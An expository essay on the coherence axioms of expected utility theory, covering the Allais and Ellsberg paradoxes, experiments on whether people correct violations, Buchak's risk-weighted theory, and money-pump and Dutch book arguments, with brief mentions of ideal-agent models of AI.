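# Coherence axioms for agents that break them, and ideal-agent models of AI

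## The axioms, and how people break them

Decision theory studies how agents choose, and how they should choose, when they are unsure what their actions will lead to. Its standard form, expected utility theory, assigns every possible outcome a number called its utility. An option's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and a rational agent picks the option with the highest expected utility. The theory rests on a short list of consistency conditions on preferences and probabilities, called the coherence axioms. An agent that satisfies all of them is coherent, and provably acts as if it were maximising expected utility.

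Economists build models of consumers and investors on this result, and some AI researchers use it to reason about machines more capable than any that exist. But since the 1950s, economists and psychologists have recorded ways in which people break the axioms. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) found in *Sparks of Rationality* that the language models behind today's chatbots break them too, though less often when they reason before answering. Anyone who still wants to use the axioms has to explain what purpose they serve for an agent that does not obey them.

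### Four conditions on preference

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out the best-known list of axioms in the 1940s. The options in their theory are lotteries, which assign known probabilities to outcomes. The notation A ≼ B means that the agent finds B at least as good as A, and A ∼ B means that it is indifferent, finding each at least as good as the other. The lottery pA + (1−p)C yields A with probability p and C otherwise, where A and C may themselves be lotteries.

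*Completeness* requires that for any A and B, A ≼ B or B ≼ A, or both. For any two dishes on a menu, a diner with complete preferences prefers one or would be equally happy with either.

*Transitivity* requires that if A ≼ B and B ≼ C, then A ≼ C. Someone who finds tea at least as good as water, and coffee at least as good as tea, must find coffee at least as good as water.

The *continuity* axiom requires that if A ≼ B ≼ C, then pA + (1−p)C ∼ B for some probability p. Most people will cross a road to pick up a ten-dollar bill, accepting a minute chance of death for a small gain, even though they would deny being willing to risk death for ten dollars.

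*Independence* requires that, for any C and any p above zero, A ≼ B if and only if pA + (1−p)C ≼ pB + (1−p)C. For example, a diner who prefers fish to steak should also prefer "fish if the kitchen is open, otherwise a sandwich" to "steak if the kitchen is open, otherwise a sandwich". The sandwich is common to both plans, so it should not affect the ranking.

All four axioms have critics. Completeness seems plausible for choices from a menu, but much less so for a choice between two more people learning to read and two more people living to sixty, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015). Whether it holds depends largely on what "prefer" means. If a preference is only a disposition to choose, completeness holds automatically, because the agent will end up choosing something. But an agent may not have judged either option better, so completeness can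 fail if preferences are judgements of that kind. Transitivity has a more practical defence. An agent with cyclical preferences can be caught in a money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it certainly worse off by its own preferences.

### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

Their result is a representation theorem, meaning a proof that preferences satisfy certain axioms if and only if they can be described as maximising some quantity. Here the quantity is expected utility. An agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function u, giving each outcome a number, such that for any lotteries L and M

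L ≼ M exactly when EU(L) ≤ EU(M), where EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …

and p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities with which L yields the outcomes x₁, x₂ and so on. The function is unique except for the choice of a zero point and a unit, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures.

A small example shows how utilities can be derived from preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy imagines a traveller who ranks Amsterdam as the worst holiday, Bangkok as the middle one and Cardiff as the best. We can set the utility of Amsterdam at 0 and that of Cardiff at 1. By continuity, some lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam is exactly as good to her as Bangkok for certain. If that lottery has a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, Bangkok gets a utility of 3/4. If she is then offered a 40% chance of Bangkok and a 60% chance of Amsterdam, independence lets her swap Bangkok for the lottery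 she finds equally good. Provided she treats chances within chances by the ordinary rules of probability, she now has a 0.4 × 3/4 = 30% chance of Cardiff and a 70% chance of Amsterdam. The expected utility of the original offer is also 0.4 × 3/4 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.3. Any lottery over the three cities reduces in this way to a single chance of Cardiff. Independence ensures that she prefers the larger chance, and completeness and transitivity put all the lotteries into one order.

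The theorem describes what follows if an agent satisfies the axioms. It does not imply that any person, firm or machine does satisfy them, or ought to, so someone who thinks independence is a mistake can still accept the proof. Nor does it imply that a coherent agent calculates utilities. The traveller only needs preferences that fit together, and she can have any taste for risk. A person can coherently prefer 400,000 for certain to an even chance of a million, since her utility function may rise steeply over the first few hundred thousand and flatten afterwards. A choice that merely looks cautious is therefore not evidence against the axioms, which would require a pattern across several choices.

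### Probabilities out of preferences

In von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries, the probabilities are given, as in roulette. A mountaineer deciding whether to try for a summit has to judge the weather without known probabilities. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the statistician Leonard Savage addressed such cases by deriving both probabilities and utilities from preferences.

Savage's options are acts, and an act assigns an outcome to each possible state of the world. Going out without an umbrella, for example, yields a comfortable stroll if it stays dry and a miserable one if it rains. An agent's preferences between acts can reveal her beliefs. If she would rather receive a prize if it rains than receive the same prize if it stays dry, she considers rain more likely. This inference requires some regularity in her preferences, which Savage set out in seven axioms. One combines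 completeness and transitivity. Another, the Sure Thing Principle, is his counterpart to independence, and requires the agent to rank two acts without regard to the states in which they lead to the same outcome. Two more require that her ranking of outcomes not depend on which state occurs, and that her view of which event is more likely not depend on the size of the prize. The other three are technical: she must not be indifferent between everything, the states must divide finely enough, and a final condition only extends the result to acts with infinitely many possible outcomes.

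If an agent's preferences satisfy all seven of Savage's axioms, there is exactly one probability function P, and a utility function u, such that the agent ranks acts by the sum of u(outcome in state s) × P(s) over all states. Savage thus derives the laws of probability from axioms about preference, so an agent whose bets fit no probability function has broken at least one of those axioms.

### Allais's two choices

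In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais published a pair of choices designed to make trouble for independence. He set them in francs, with prizes of 100 million and 500 million; the early experimenters turned these into 1 million and 5 million dollars. The first choice is between

- A: 1 million for certain;
- B: a 10% chance of 5 million, an 89% chance of 1 million and a 1% chance of nothing.

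The second is between

- C: an 11% chance of 1 million, otherwise nothing;
- D: a 10% chance of 5 million, otherwise nothing.

Many people take A in the first choice and D in the second. When they could have A, it would be painful to take B and be the one in a hundred who leaves with nothing. In the second choice, they will most likely get nothing whichever option they take, and a 10% chance feels much the same as 11%, so they may as well try for the bigger prize.

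No utility function fits both answers. Choosing A over B means

u(1m) > 0.10 u(5m) + 0.89 u(1m) + 0.01 u(0).

Take 0.89 u(1m) from both sides:

0.11 u(1m) > 0.10 u(5m) + 0.01 u(0).

Choosing D over C means

0.10 u(5m) + 0.90 u(0) > 0.11 u(1m) + 0.89 u(0).

Take 0.89 u(0) from both sides:

0.10 u(5m) + 0.01 u(0) > 0.11 u(1m).

This reverses the earlier inequality. The derivation assumed nothing about u, so no amount of risk aversion can make the pair consistent.

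It is easier to see which axiom has failed if one ticket out of a hundred decides the prize.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million |
| B | nothing | 5 million | 1 million |
| C | 1 million | 1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | 5 million | nothing |

A and B pay the same on tickets 12 to 100, and so do C and D. Cover the last column and the two choices are identical. Independence requires the chooser to ignore that column, and people who answer A and D are letting it sway them. (They could reply that "nothing, having turned down a sure million" is a different and worse outcome than plain "nothing". That would dissolve the contradiction, at the price of a theory that forbids much less.)

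### How well the Allais finding holds up

The share of people who make Allais's pair of choices depends heavily on the experiment's design. In *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022) reanalyzed data from 81 experiments in 29 studies and concluded that the paradox is fragile. It tends to appear when the prizes are large and hypothetical, when the middle prize is close to the top one, and when participants see the lotteries as plain lists of probabilities rather than in stages.

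Violation rates vary widely between experiments. In a 1989 experiment with hypothetical prizes in the millions, listed in a manuscript by Blavatskyy and colleagues, 44% of 236 participants chose A and D, while 7% made the opposite error and chose B and C. When other researchers gave students the same probabilities but a top prize of about 28 dollars, only 5% to 8% violated expected utility in either direction. Switching from A to B moves 11 percentage points of probability away from the middle prize, 10 to the top prize and 1 to the bottom. When experimenters split the moved probability about evenly, B and C often became the more common violation, and in one experiment 56% of participants chose that pair.

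Allais's pattern can fairly be called "fragile", but that doesn't support the axioms, because choosing B with C also breaks independence. Across the experiments in the manuscript, the share of participants whose two answers fit some utility function ranged from 26% to 95%, and someone answering by coin toss would give a fitting pair half the time. The small-stakes results also leave the original question open. No experiment on the list that paid real money had a top prize above 1,700 dollars, and among the paid experiments larger prizes made Allais's pattern more frequent.

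Economists have also argued about the role of noise, focusing on a related effect that Allais described, the common-ratio effect. People choose first between 3,000 dollars for certain and an 80% chance of 4,000, and then between a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000. The second choice divides both chances by four, so an expected utility maximiser who takes the sure 3,000 must also take the 25% chance, but many people switch. Some switches may be slips. Dividing the chances by four also cuts the difference in expected utility to a quarter, so a slip of a given size changes the second choice more easily than the first. Suppose everyone maximises expected utility and prefers the sure 3,000, but random error leaves only 80% choosing it. On a standard error curve, only about 59% will then choose the 25% chance. If the slips are independent, about 33% of people will show the common-ratio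 pattern and 12% the reverse, even though everyone's underlying preferences are consistent with expected utility.

McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, tried to get round this by asking 900 participants for two valuations: the sure sum that is as good as the gamble, and the sum that makes the scaled-down options equal. A coherent person names the same sum both times. They found no systematic common-ratio preference.

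In *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026) objected that the usual model of noise already assumes violations of independence. If the utility of each lottery gets a fresh random error, the agent's preferences at any given moment violate independence with probability one. They proved that average valuations are a biased test under that model, and that under looser assumptions, which include the model as a special case, a very wide range of average valuations is consistent with expected utility. They proposed a stricter test based on plain choices, which counts an effect only when a majority takes the sure thing and a majority also takes the riskier scaled-down gamble. They applied it to 143 experimental designs with 14,909 observations, gathered by Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2022) in *How common is the common-ratio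 effect?*, and found that 41% of the designs show the effect and 7% the reverse. In the data of McGranaghan and colleagues, both figures are 10%, which Echenique and Tserenjigmid attribute to parameters outside the range that earlier experimenters favoured.

So noise does not explain everything, and the classic demonstrations use a fairly small range of prizes and probabilities in which certainty strongly attracts people. It is less clear what should replace expected utility as a description of how people choose. McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, mapped both of Allais's effects over a much wider range of parameters and found regularities that the leading rival theories do not fit either.

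### Ellsberg's urn

Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 example concerns probabilities. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls. A second holds 100 balls, each red or black, in unknown proportion. A person wins a prize by correctly naming the colour of a ball drawn from an urn. Most people would rather bet on red from the known urn than on red from the unknown one, and the same is true for black. If bets reveal beliefs in the way Savage proposed, these people give red and black in the unknown urn a probability below one half each. The two probabilities must add up to one, so no assignment of probabilities fits both preferences.

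One reason to be cautious about the laboratory evidence is that somebody else does know the "unknown" odds in typical experiments, as Chen and Schonger (2022) point out in *Is Ambiguity Aversion a Preference?* A participant may suspect that the experimenter has stacked the urn, in which case avoiding it is ordinary prudence.

The results of *A Two-Ball Ellsberg Paradox* (Jabarian and Lazarus, 2022) are harder to explain by suspicion. A representative sample of 708 Americans, playing for real incentives, chose between a bet with known odds and an ambiguous bet that always offered a better chance of winning. One such ambiguous bet pays if two balls drawn from the unknown urn, with the first replaced before the second draw, have the same colour. If the share of red is q, the chance of winning is q² + (1−q)², which is never below one half, so the bet beats a known 49% chance whatever the urn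 contains. In the experiment, 55% of participants still chose the known odds, and the design indicated that misunderstanding was not the main reason. Existing theories of ambiguity aversion cannot explain this, because they attribute the avoidance of unknown odds to fear that those odds may turn out worse.

### Three questions about one set of axioms

Whether these violations count against expected utility theory depends on which question the theory is meant to answer. The descriptive question is how agents do choose, and the Allais and Ellsberg experiments are evidence on it. The normative question is how an ideally rational agent would choose. Classical economists often took expected utility theory as an answer to the descriptive question, whereas the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* treats it as an answer to the normative one. Counting how many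 people violate an axiom cannot settle the normative question. If most people choose A and D, they may all be making the same error, or the independence axiom may be wrong about rationality, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. Savage himself gave the common answers at first and later corrected them.

The prescriptive question is what advice would help a real agent choose better, and its answer does not necessarily follow from the answers to the other two. A financial adviser may be convinced that reason requires independence and still have a client who cannot apply the axiom, or who would choose worse by trying to. Drawing up the ticket table might help that client even if explaining the axiom would not.

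The axioms have a further use, distinct from these, in ideal-agent models, which treat a system as a perfectly coherent maximiser of expected utility although no real system is one. Economists model shoppers this way, and AI researchers have modelled future machines this way. Someone can use such a model without believing that the system is coherent or that it should be. Engineers similarly calculate with frictionless surfaces, but they can measure friction and know roughly how much error comes from ignoring it. For an agent that breaks the axioms, somebody has to do the corresponding work of establishing how far it is from the ideal and which of the model's conclusions still hold.

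The axioms might still have a use when an agent breaks them. The agent might use them as a standard for correcting its choices, or as protection against people who would exploit its inconsistencies. They might be an ideal worth approaching even if the agent never reaches it. An observer might need them to make sense of the agent's behaviour at all. Or they might describe what the agent will become as it grows more capable, a claim people have made far more often about AI than about humans.

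## The axioms as a standard for correcting one's own choices

Savage answered Allais's two choice problems over lunch in Paris in May 1952, at the conference where he was presenting his own axioms. He took the sure prize in the first and the long shot in the second, as many people do, and so broke the Sure Thing Principle. He kept the principle and wrote in *The Foundations of Statistics* that one of his answers had been an error, which he had since corrected. On this view, the axioms matter to people who break them because those people will want to follow them once they see the conflict.

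### Savage's hundred tickets

Savage devised the ticket table used earlier to set out Allais's gambles A to D. In his version the prizes were $500,000 and $2.5 million.

Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020), in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, reconstruct what Savage did next. He set aside tickets 12 to 100 and asked himself whether, for the other eleven, he would sell an outright gift of $500,000 for ten chances in eleven of winning $2.5 million. He consulted his own taste and found he would keep the gift. He therefore still preferred A to B, but now preferred C to D.

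The table makes it easier to see a difference that the original wording obscures. Someone who reads that C has an 89% chance of nothing and D a 90% chance will hardly notice the extra percentage point. In the table that point is ticket 1, and it is the only one of the first eleven tickets that makes the fortune risky instead of certain. The table does not show which answer to change, though. A person who would gladly sell the gift should keep D and give up A.

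Savage admitted that "error" was a strange word for a preference. His example was a man buying a car for $2,134.56 who is tempted to add a radio because the total, $2,228.41, seems hardly different. The man then reflects that if he already owned the car, he would certainly not pay $93.85 for a radio. Dietrich and colleagues object that neither story explains why the second way of looking is the correct one. Savage came to approve of the ticket table as the right way to see the problem, but he had not misread the odds at lunch or made an arithmetic mistake. Even after he approved of the table, he still felt drawn to D. Another person could agree with every step, notice that her two preferences now clash, and find that the new preference fades.

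One can also object to the table itself. Allais gave only the probability of each prize. The table adds that a single draw settles both C and D, so that every ticket on which C pays nothing also pays nothing under D. Someone might prefer C when one ticket decides both, because drawing ticket 1 would then be painful, but prefer D when the tickets come from two separate drums. She would be obeying the Sure Thing Principle but breaking the reduction principle, which holds that only the probabilities of the outcomes matter. If she also accepts the reduction principle, her preferences run in a circle: she prefers C to D, is indifferent between D and two-drum D, prefers two-drum D to two-drum C, and is indifferent between two-drum C and C. *Reconsiderations in the foundations of decision under uncertainty* (1987) suggests that the dispute between Allais and Savage can be refocused on transitivity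 and the reduction principle.

### Decision analysis

In the 1960s Howard Raiffa at Harvard and Ronald Howard at Stanford turned this kind of self-correction into a professional service, decision analysis. Ralph Keeney, Raiffa's co-author on decisions with several objectives, described the field as a formal version of common sense for problems too complicated for informal common sense. The analyst trusts a client's answers to simple questions more than her immediate reaction to a complicated one, and uses the axioms to work out an answer to the complicated question from the simple answers.

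Suppose a client is suing for $900,000 and has an offer to settle for $300,000. She tells her analyst that the judge is 60% likely to admit a key document, and that she is 70% likely to win with it and 20% likely to win without it. He then asks what chance of getting $900,000, and otherwise nothing, would be exactly as good to her as $300,000 for certain, and she says 60%. By the laws of probability, her chance of winning is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 50%. That is less than 60%, so her answers imply that she should settle.

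Suppose she objects that she has always felt her chance was about 65%. If her other figures stand, that would require a 95% chance of winning with the document, since 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.65. She may decide that nobody is 95% sure of a jury and drop the 65%. Or she may realise that she was too pessimistic about the case without the document and revise that figure instead. The analyst can show her that the numbers are inconsistent, but cannot use the axioms to work out which one is wrong. The same is true of preferences. If someone picks x over y, y over z and z over x, at least one of those choices has to change, and Dietrich and colleagues note that the circle alone does not identify which. Savage reported that when he caught himself in such a circle he never found it hard to reverse one of the preferences, though a client might find it harder.

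Raiffa also tried this sort of persuasion on Ellsberg's urn. He suggested that anyone reluctant to bet on the urn with unknown proportions could toss a fair coin to decide which colour to name. If the share of red balls is q, the chance of winning is then q/2 + (1−q)/2, which is one half whatever q is. Many people find this a good reason to stop avoiding the unknown urn. Others reply that tossing a coin is a different bet from naming red outright. They are right, but people disagree about whether the difference should matter.

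Decision analysis requires clients to accept the axioms, but not to satisfy them already. Bell, Raiffa and Tversky observe that even transitivity belongs to most normative models rather than all of them. The method therefore depends partly on the factual claim that people who see a conflict between an axiom and one of their choices will side with the axiom.

### What people do when somebody explains the axiom

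Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested the claim in *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974). They gave 29 people Allais's choices, with hypothetical prizes, and 59% gave Allais's answers. Those people then read Savage's argument, attributed to a fictional Dr S. The others, who had taken the less risky gamble both times, read an argument for Allais's answers, attributed to a fictional Dr A. Everyone could then choose again. Dietrich and colleagues recount that most people in both groups kept their original answers, and that Dr A was slightly more persuasive. With 29 participants, that difference is not statistically significant, but the experiment did show that not everyone changes their mind as Savage did.

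In a later replication, 147 participants played for real money. They saw each gamble as a strip of 100 tickets, a layout similar to Savage's table. Even so, 41% violated the principle, about as often in the reverse direction as in Allais's. Each participant then read an argument against his or her choices. Of the 60 who had violated the principle, 32 began obeying it after reading Savage's argument. Of the 87 who had obeyed it, 33 stopped after reading the case for Allais, and 31 of those adopted his pair of answers. The overall rate of violation stayed about the same, but 50 people now gave Allais's answers and only 11 gave the reverse.

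Counting every change of side, 53% of the people who read Savage's argument switched, compared with 38% of those who read Allais's. Allais's argument gained 31 people and Savage's won back only 16 who had started with Allais's answers, but more people read Allais's. More notably, half of Savage's converts had started with the reverse pattern, B with C, for which nobody has offered a justification. People gave up that pattern readily, as they would a mistake. Of Savage's readers who had started with Allais's answers, 16 adopted the principle and 17 kept their answers.

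Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, found much more support for Savage's view. They asked people about the axioms first. In their main experiment, 110 participants, mostly students at Ohio State University, looked at six general rules, illustrated with coloured circles that stood for unknown lotteries. The rules were transitivity, independence, a condition closely related to independence, and three consistency conditions outside the usual list, such as never choosing a lottery that another beats at every prize level. For each rule, participants decided whether to have their choices follow it automatically or to choose for themselves. For example, if someone adopted transitivity and then chose lottery A over B and B over C, they would automatically get A rather than C if that decision was drawn for payment.

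About 85% adopted each rule. To test whether people would adopt any rule they were offered, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each one, for example "if you prefer A to B and B to C, you get C over A". Only about 10% adopted those. For independence, 83% adopted the rule and 14% adopted its opposite.

The participants next made 33 lottery choices, which Nielsen and Rehbeck had picked to provoke violations. Wanting to follow a rule did not help participants follow it, and 75% of those who had adopted independence broke it at least once. Finally, the participants saw each conflict between their choices and a rule they had adopted, and could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing. Across the six rules, they changed their choices to fit the rule in 47% of conflicts, dropped the rule in 13% and left things as they were in 37%. Nielsen and Rehbeck treat the 47% as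 mistakes by the participants' own standards.

The average conceals a large difference between rules.

| Rule | Conflicts | Left as it was | Dropped the rule | Changed choices to fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transitivity, laboratory | 41 | 17% | 5% | 66% |
| Independence, laboratory | 96 | 47% | 16% | 34% |
| Opposite of independence, laboratory | 29 | 38% | 28% | 24% |
| Independence, online | 471 | 40% | 24% | 31% |
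| Opposite of independence, online | 216 | 41% | 22% | 31% |

(In the remaining cases people made some other combination of changes.) The online figures come from a shorter experiment with 500 people recruited through the platform Prolific, and they weaken Savage's case. Online participants who had adopted the opposite of independence, a rule that Nielsen and Rehbeck designed to be unappealing, changed their choices to fit it exactly as often as others did to fit independence. In the laboratory, people changed their choices to fit independence more often than to fit its opposite, but the difference was not statistically significant. Nielsen and Rehbeck plausibly point out that online participants pay less attention and that independence is arguably the most complex of the six rules. Still, the evidence that people correct themselves on reflection is good for transitivity and weak for independence,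 the axiom that Allais and Savage disagreed about.

### Endorsement or deference

A person who changes an answer after an economist points out a problem may have been persuaded by the axiom, or may just be going along with the economist. This is a concern with earlier experiments. In 1968, for example, Kenneth MacCrimmon discussed violations with his participants before letting them revise their answers. Nielsen and Rehbeck instead show participants that their choices conflict with a rule they selected themselves, and don't hint at whether to change the choices or the rule. Participants rarely selected the opposite rules, which is strong evidence that people don't adopt rules simply because they are offered.

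That evidence concerns how people adopt rules, but deference could still affect how they revise their choices. Nielsen and Rehbeck gave the online participants a cognitive reflection test, which uses puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. Among those who scored below average, 36% changed their lottery choices to fit independence and 17% dropped the rule. Among those who scored above average, 27% changed their choices and 30% dropped the rule. People who changed their choices to fit the rule made their first click after 28 seconds, compared with 41 for those who dropped it. Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest that the faster group may strongly prefer the axiom or may welcome a rule's help with choices they found hard. One participant reported switching precisely the choices that had been most troubling. But the online screen offered "choices that the rule would make for me" as a ready-made option,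 and people quickly accepting a convenient answer would produce the same data.

Deference explains the results of the written-argument experiments less well. Participants moved towards the axiom or away from it depending on what they read, and in a companion experiment they switched no more often after reading one argument than after reading both. They seem to have been weighing reasons, and they found reasons on both sides, which is a problem for the axiom.

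No experiment of this kind tests completeness. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants had to pick a lottery, so they could not report having no preference. Savage's method doesn't address completeness either, because it replaces one preference with another. Dietrich and colleagues say that how he would correct a missing preference remains an open question.

### Gilboa's definition of rationality

The economist Itzhak Gilboa defines behaviour as rational for a person if she does not want to change it when someone shows her an analysis of it. He therefore thinks decision theorists should "preach" the classical axioms and see who converts. Suppose two people give Allais's answers and then hear Savage's explanation. If one wants to change an answer and the other does not, the original answers were irrational for the first person and rational for the second. An axiom can therefore bind one agent and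 not another, even when both have made the same choices.

Ellsberg's colleagues would have divided in the same way. His *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* describes how decision theorists reacted when they found that their bets on his urns broke the axioms. Some broke them cheerfully, and others did so with regret but persistently. Raiffa was tempted to break them, felt guilty about it and went back to do more analysis.

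The definition has the merit of taking "by her own standards" literally, but it makes rationality depend on who does the explaining. In the replication with 147 participants, 33 people obeyed the Sure Thing Principle until they read the case for Allais. By Gilboa's test, their obedience was irrational for them, but a reply from Savage might have reversed that verdict. Someone who keeps her answers because she has not understood the explanation also passes the test. Some participants in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment left a conflict unresolved even though they still wanted to follow the rule that their choices broke, and they seem to pass too. Some of them were probably just tired. In a version of the experiment where choosing for oneself cost a dollar, participants left 33% of their first conflicts unresolved and 65% of their last.

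Savage would have rejected the definition, according to Dietrich and colleagues. He thought of the Sure Thing Principle as something like a rule of logic, binding on everyone. Allais's example worried him because he felt he could not honestly defend a principle whose consequences he rejected after careful thought. Once he had resolved that worry, he did not count other people's refusals to follow the principle as evidence against it, just as widespread errors in arithmetic would not be evidence against addition.

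### Reflecting and keeping the Allais answers

Allais also thought he was talking about rationality. Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, shows from the records of the Paris conference that Allais offered his example as an argument about "the rational man" and not "the real man", and that economists turned it into an empirical refutation only decades later. Allais held that very prudent people choose A and D, and that some of them know probability theory perfectly well. Mongin draws a stricter test than Gilboa's from Allais's writings. Experimenters should record people's reasons as well as their choices, pick out those who reason well, and see which decision rules they endorse. A few of Allais's followers tried this in the 1970s. The approach screens out people who have misunderstood the question, but experimenters must decide what counts as reasoning well without presupposing which decision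 rules are right.

The philosopher Lara Buchak gave the prudent chooser a worked-out theory in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). Expected utility theory describes an agent by what she wants (utilities) and what she believes (probabilities). Buchak adds how much weight she gives to the better and worse possibilities within a gamble, which she represents by a function r that turns a probability into a weight. The value of a gamble is its worst outcome, plus each possible improvement multiplied by the weight of the chance of getting at least that much. With outcomes x₁, x₂, x₃ from worst to best,

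value = u(x₁) + r(chance of x₂ or better) × [u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + r(chance of x₃) × [u(x₃) − u(x₂)].

If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², the agent is cautious, and an improvement has to be very likely before it counts for much. Let the utilities of nothing, $500,000 and $2.5 million be 0, 1 and 2. Then

- A is worth 1;
- B is worth 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901;
- C is worth 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121;
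- D is worth 0.10² × 2 = 0.02.

She chooses A and D, as Allais's prudent people do, and she does so by a definite rule.

Buchak's theory implies that Savage was wrong to ignore the last column of his table. A guarantees $500,000, and B pays at least that much unless ticket 1 is drawn. Neither C nor D guarantees anything. Someone who cares about the least she can end up with therefore has a reason to treat the choice between A and B differently from the choice between C and D, but she cannot see that reason if she reads the table one column at a time.

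Expected utility theorists reply, following the economist Paul Samuelson, that butter can make bread more valuable because people eat them together, but a prize on ticket 50 cannot change the value of a prize on ticket 1 because only one ticket will come up. If the guarantee is valuable because it lets her sleep before the draw, they count that sleep as part of the outcome and include it in the utilities. Buchak answers that an agent chooses a whole gamble and may care about its minimum without feeling anything in particular.

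The reply is harder to resist when information arrives in stages. Suppose the agent in the example chooses A over B and then learns that the winning ticket is one of the first eleven. A is still worth 1 to her, but B now offers ten chances in eleven of the larger prize and is worth (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, so she now prefers B. If she had learnt that the ticket was one of the other 89, she would have been indifferent. She therefore prefers A before the news, although she knows that no news could make her prefer it afterwards. An expected utility theorist would call this a mistake, and perhaps one that someone could use to take money from her. A defender of Buchak can answer that learning the ticket is one of the first eleven raises B's chance of paying nothing from one in a hundred to one in eleven, so she is comparing different gambles from the ones she faced before.

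## The argument that incoherent agents can be exploited

Savage's method depends on the agent's agreement. If she hears him out and still keeps her Allais answers, he has nothing more to offer her. The threat of exploitation applies whether she agrees or not. It starts from the assumption that she would rather have more money than less. It concludes that if her preferences or probabilities are incoherent, somebody could take her money through trades that she finds acceptable. The argument is strongest against preferences that run in a circle and probabilities that don't add up. (Versions aimed at violations of independence and completeness, which Johan Gustafsson develops in a book on money pumps, need further assumptions.)

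### Three fruits and a one-cent fee

AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) gives the example of an agent who prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince and a quince to an apple. Suppose she will pay a cent to swap any of these fruits for one she prefers. She starts with an apple and a dollar, and a trader offers her one swap at a time.

| Swap | Fruit she now holds | Money left |
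|---|---|---|
| None yet | apple | $1.00 |
| Apple for quince | quince | $0.99 |
| Quince for pear | pear | $0.98 |
| Pear for apple | apple | $0.97 |

She agreed to every swap, and she now has the apple she started with and three cents less. After 33 rounds, she has the apple and one cent. The loss matters to her because she could have bought fruit with the money.

Sensible ways of comparing things can produce circular preferences. Suppose the shopper looks at taste, price and how long a fruit keeps, and prefers whichever of two fruits wins on more counts. The apple tastes best, followed by the pear and then the quince. The pear is cheapest, followed by the quince and then the apple. The quince keeps longest, followed by the apple and then the pear. The shopper therefore prefers the apple to the pear (on taste and keeping), the pear to the quince (on taste and price), and the quince to the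 apple (on price and keeping). In *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz describes a version with a hundred options and a hundred counts, in which every option beats the one before it on ninety-nine counts and the first option beats the last on ninety-nine as well.

Differences too small to notice can have the same effect. Cutting across a lawn saves a little time and does no visible damage, so one more crossing always seems worthwhile. A few hundred crossings ruin the lawn, and the walkers would rather nobody had crossed it.

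### Paying $1.20 for a dollar

A Dutch book is a set of bets, each fair by the agent's stated probabilities, that together lose money whatever happens. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if it rains tomorrow. Someone who puts the probability of rain at 0.6 values the ticket at 60 cents. If she also puts the probability of no rain at 0.6, she values a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't rain at 60 cents too. A trader sells her both for $1.20. Exactly one of them will pay, so she gets back $1 and loses 20 cents whether or not it rains. If she had put both probabilities at 0.4, the trader would have bought the two tickets from her for 80 cents and collected the dollar.

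The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti made this a general result in the 1930s. Suppose an agent assigns a number q to each of several propositions, and will buy or sell, for q × S, a ticket that pays S if the proposition is true. De Finetti's theorem and its converse together show that no Dutch book exists against the agent if and only if some probability measure, a function that obeys the laws of probability, agrees with her numbers on every proposition she has priced. De Finetti called numbers coherent if they are safe from Dutch books.

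One half of the result shows how the trader can make a sure profit whenever her numbers break a law of probability. If she offers a ticket that is certain to pay $1 for only 95 cents, he buys it. If she prices a ticket below zero, he takes both the ticket and her money. The remaining law requires that the probabilities of two incompatible events add up to the probability that one or the other happens. Suppose she gives Arsenal a 0.3 chance of winning the league, Chelsea 0.3, and "Arsenal or Chelsea" only 0.5. The trader sells her the two single tickets for 60 cents and buys the combined ticket from her for 50. If either club wins, she collects a dollar on one ticket and pays a dollar on another. If neither wins, no ticket pays. Either way, she loses the 10 cents she paid, on balance, at the start.

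Conversely, an agent whose betting prices obey the laws of probability is safe from a guaranteed loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* credits this result to John Kemeny and Sherman Lehman, who proved it independently in 1955. If the agent's prices match a probability measure, then by that measure each bet has an expected gain of exactly zero. Expected gains add, so any finite package of these bets also has an expected gain of zero. A package that lost money in every case would have a negative expected gain, so no such package exists.

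The argument depends on the converse claim, that coherent people are not open to guaranteed losses. If they were, the prospect of such a loss would be no reason to become coherent.

The philosopher Alan Hájek noticed another gap in the argument. The trader who sold the two rain tickets at 60 cents each could instead have bought them at that price, and the incoherent agent would then have made 20 cents for certain. By the same logic, this certain gain seems to be a reason to be incoherent. Hájek answers by letting agents accept bets they find favourable, as well as those they find exactly fair. A coherent agent can then also make a certain gain, such as when someone sells it both rain tickets for 45 cents each, but only an incoherent agent will accept a package of bets that is certain to lose.

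### Prices, trades and traders

Both versions of the argument assume that the agent pays for what she prefers, that she judges each trade on its own, and that someone offers her the trades, but each of these assumptions can be false.

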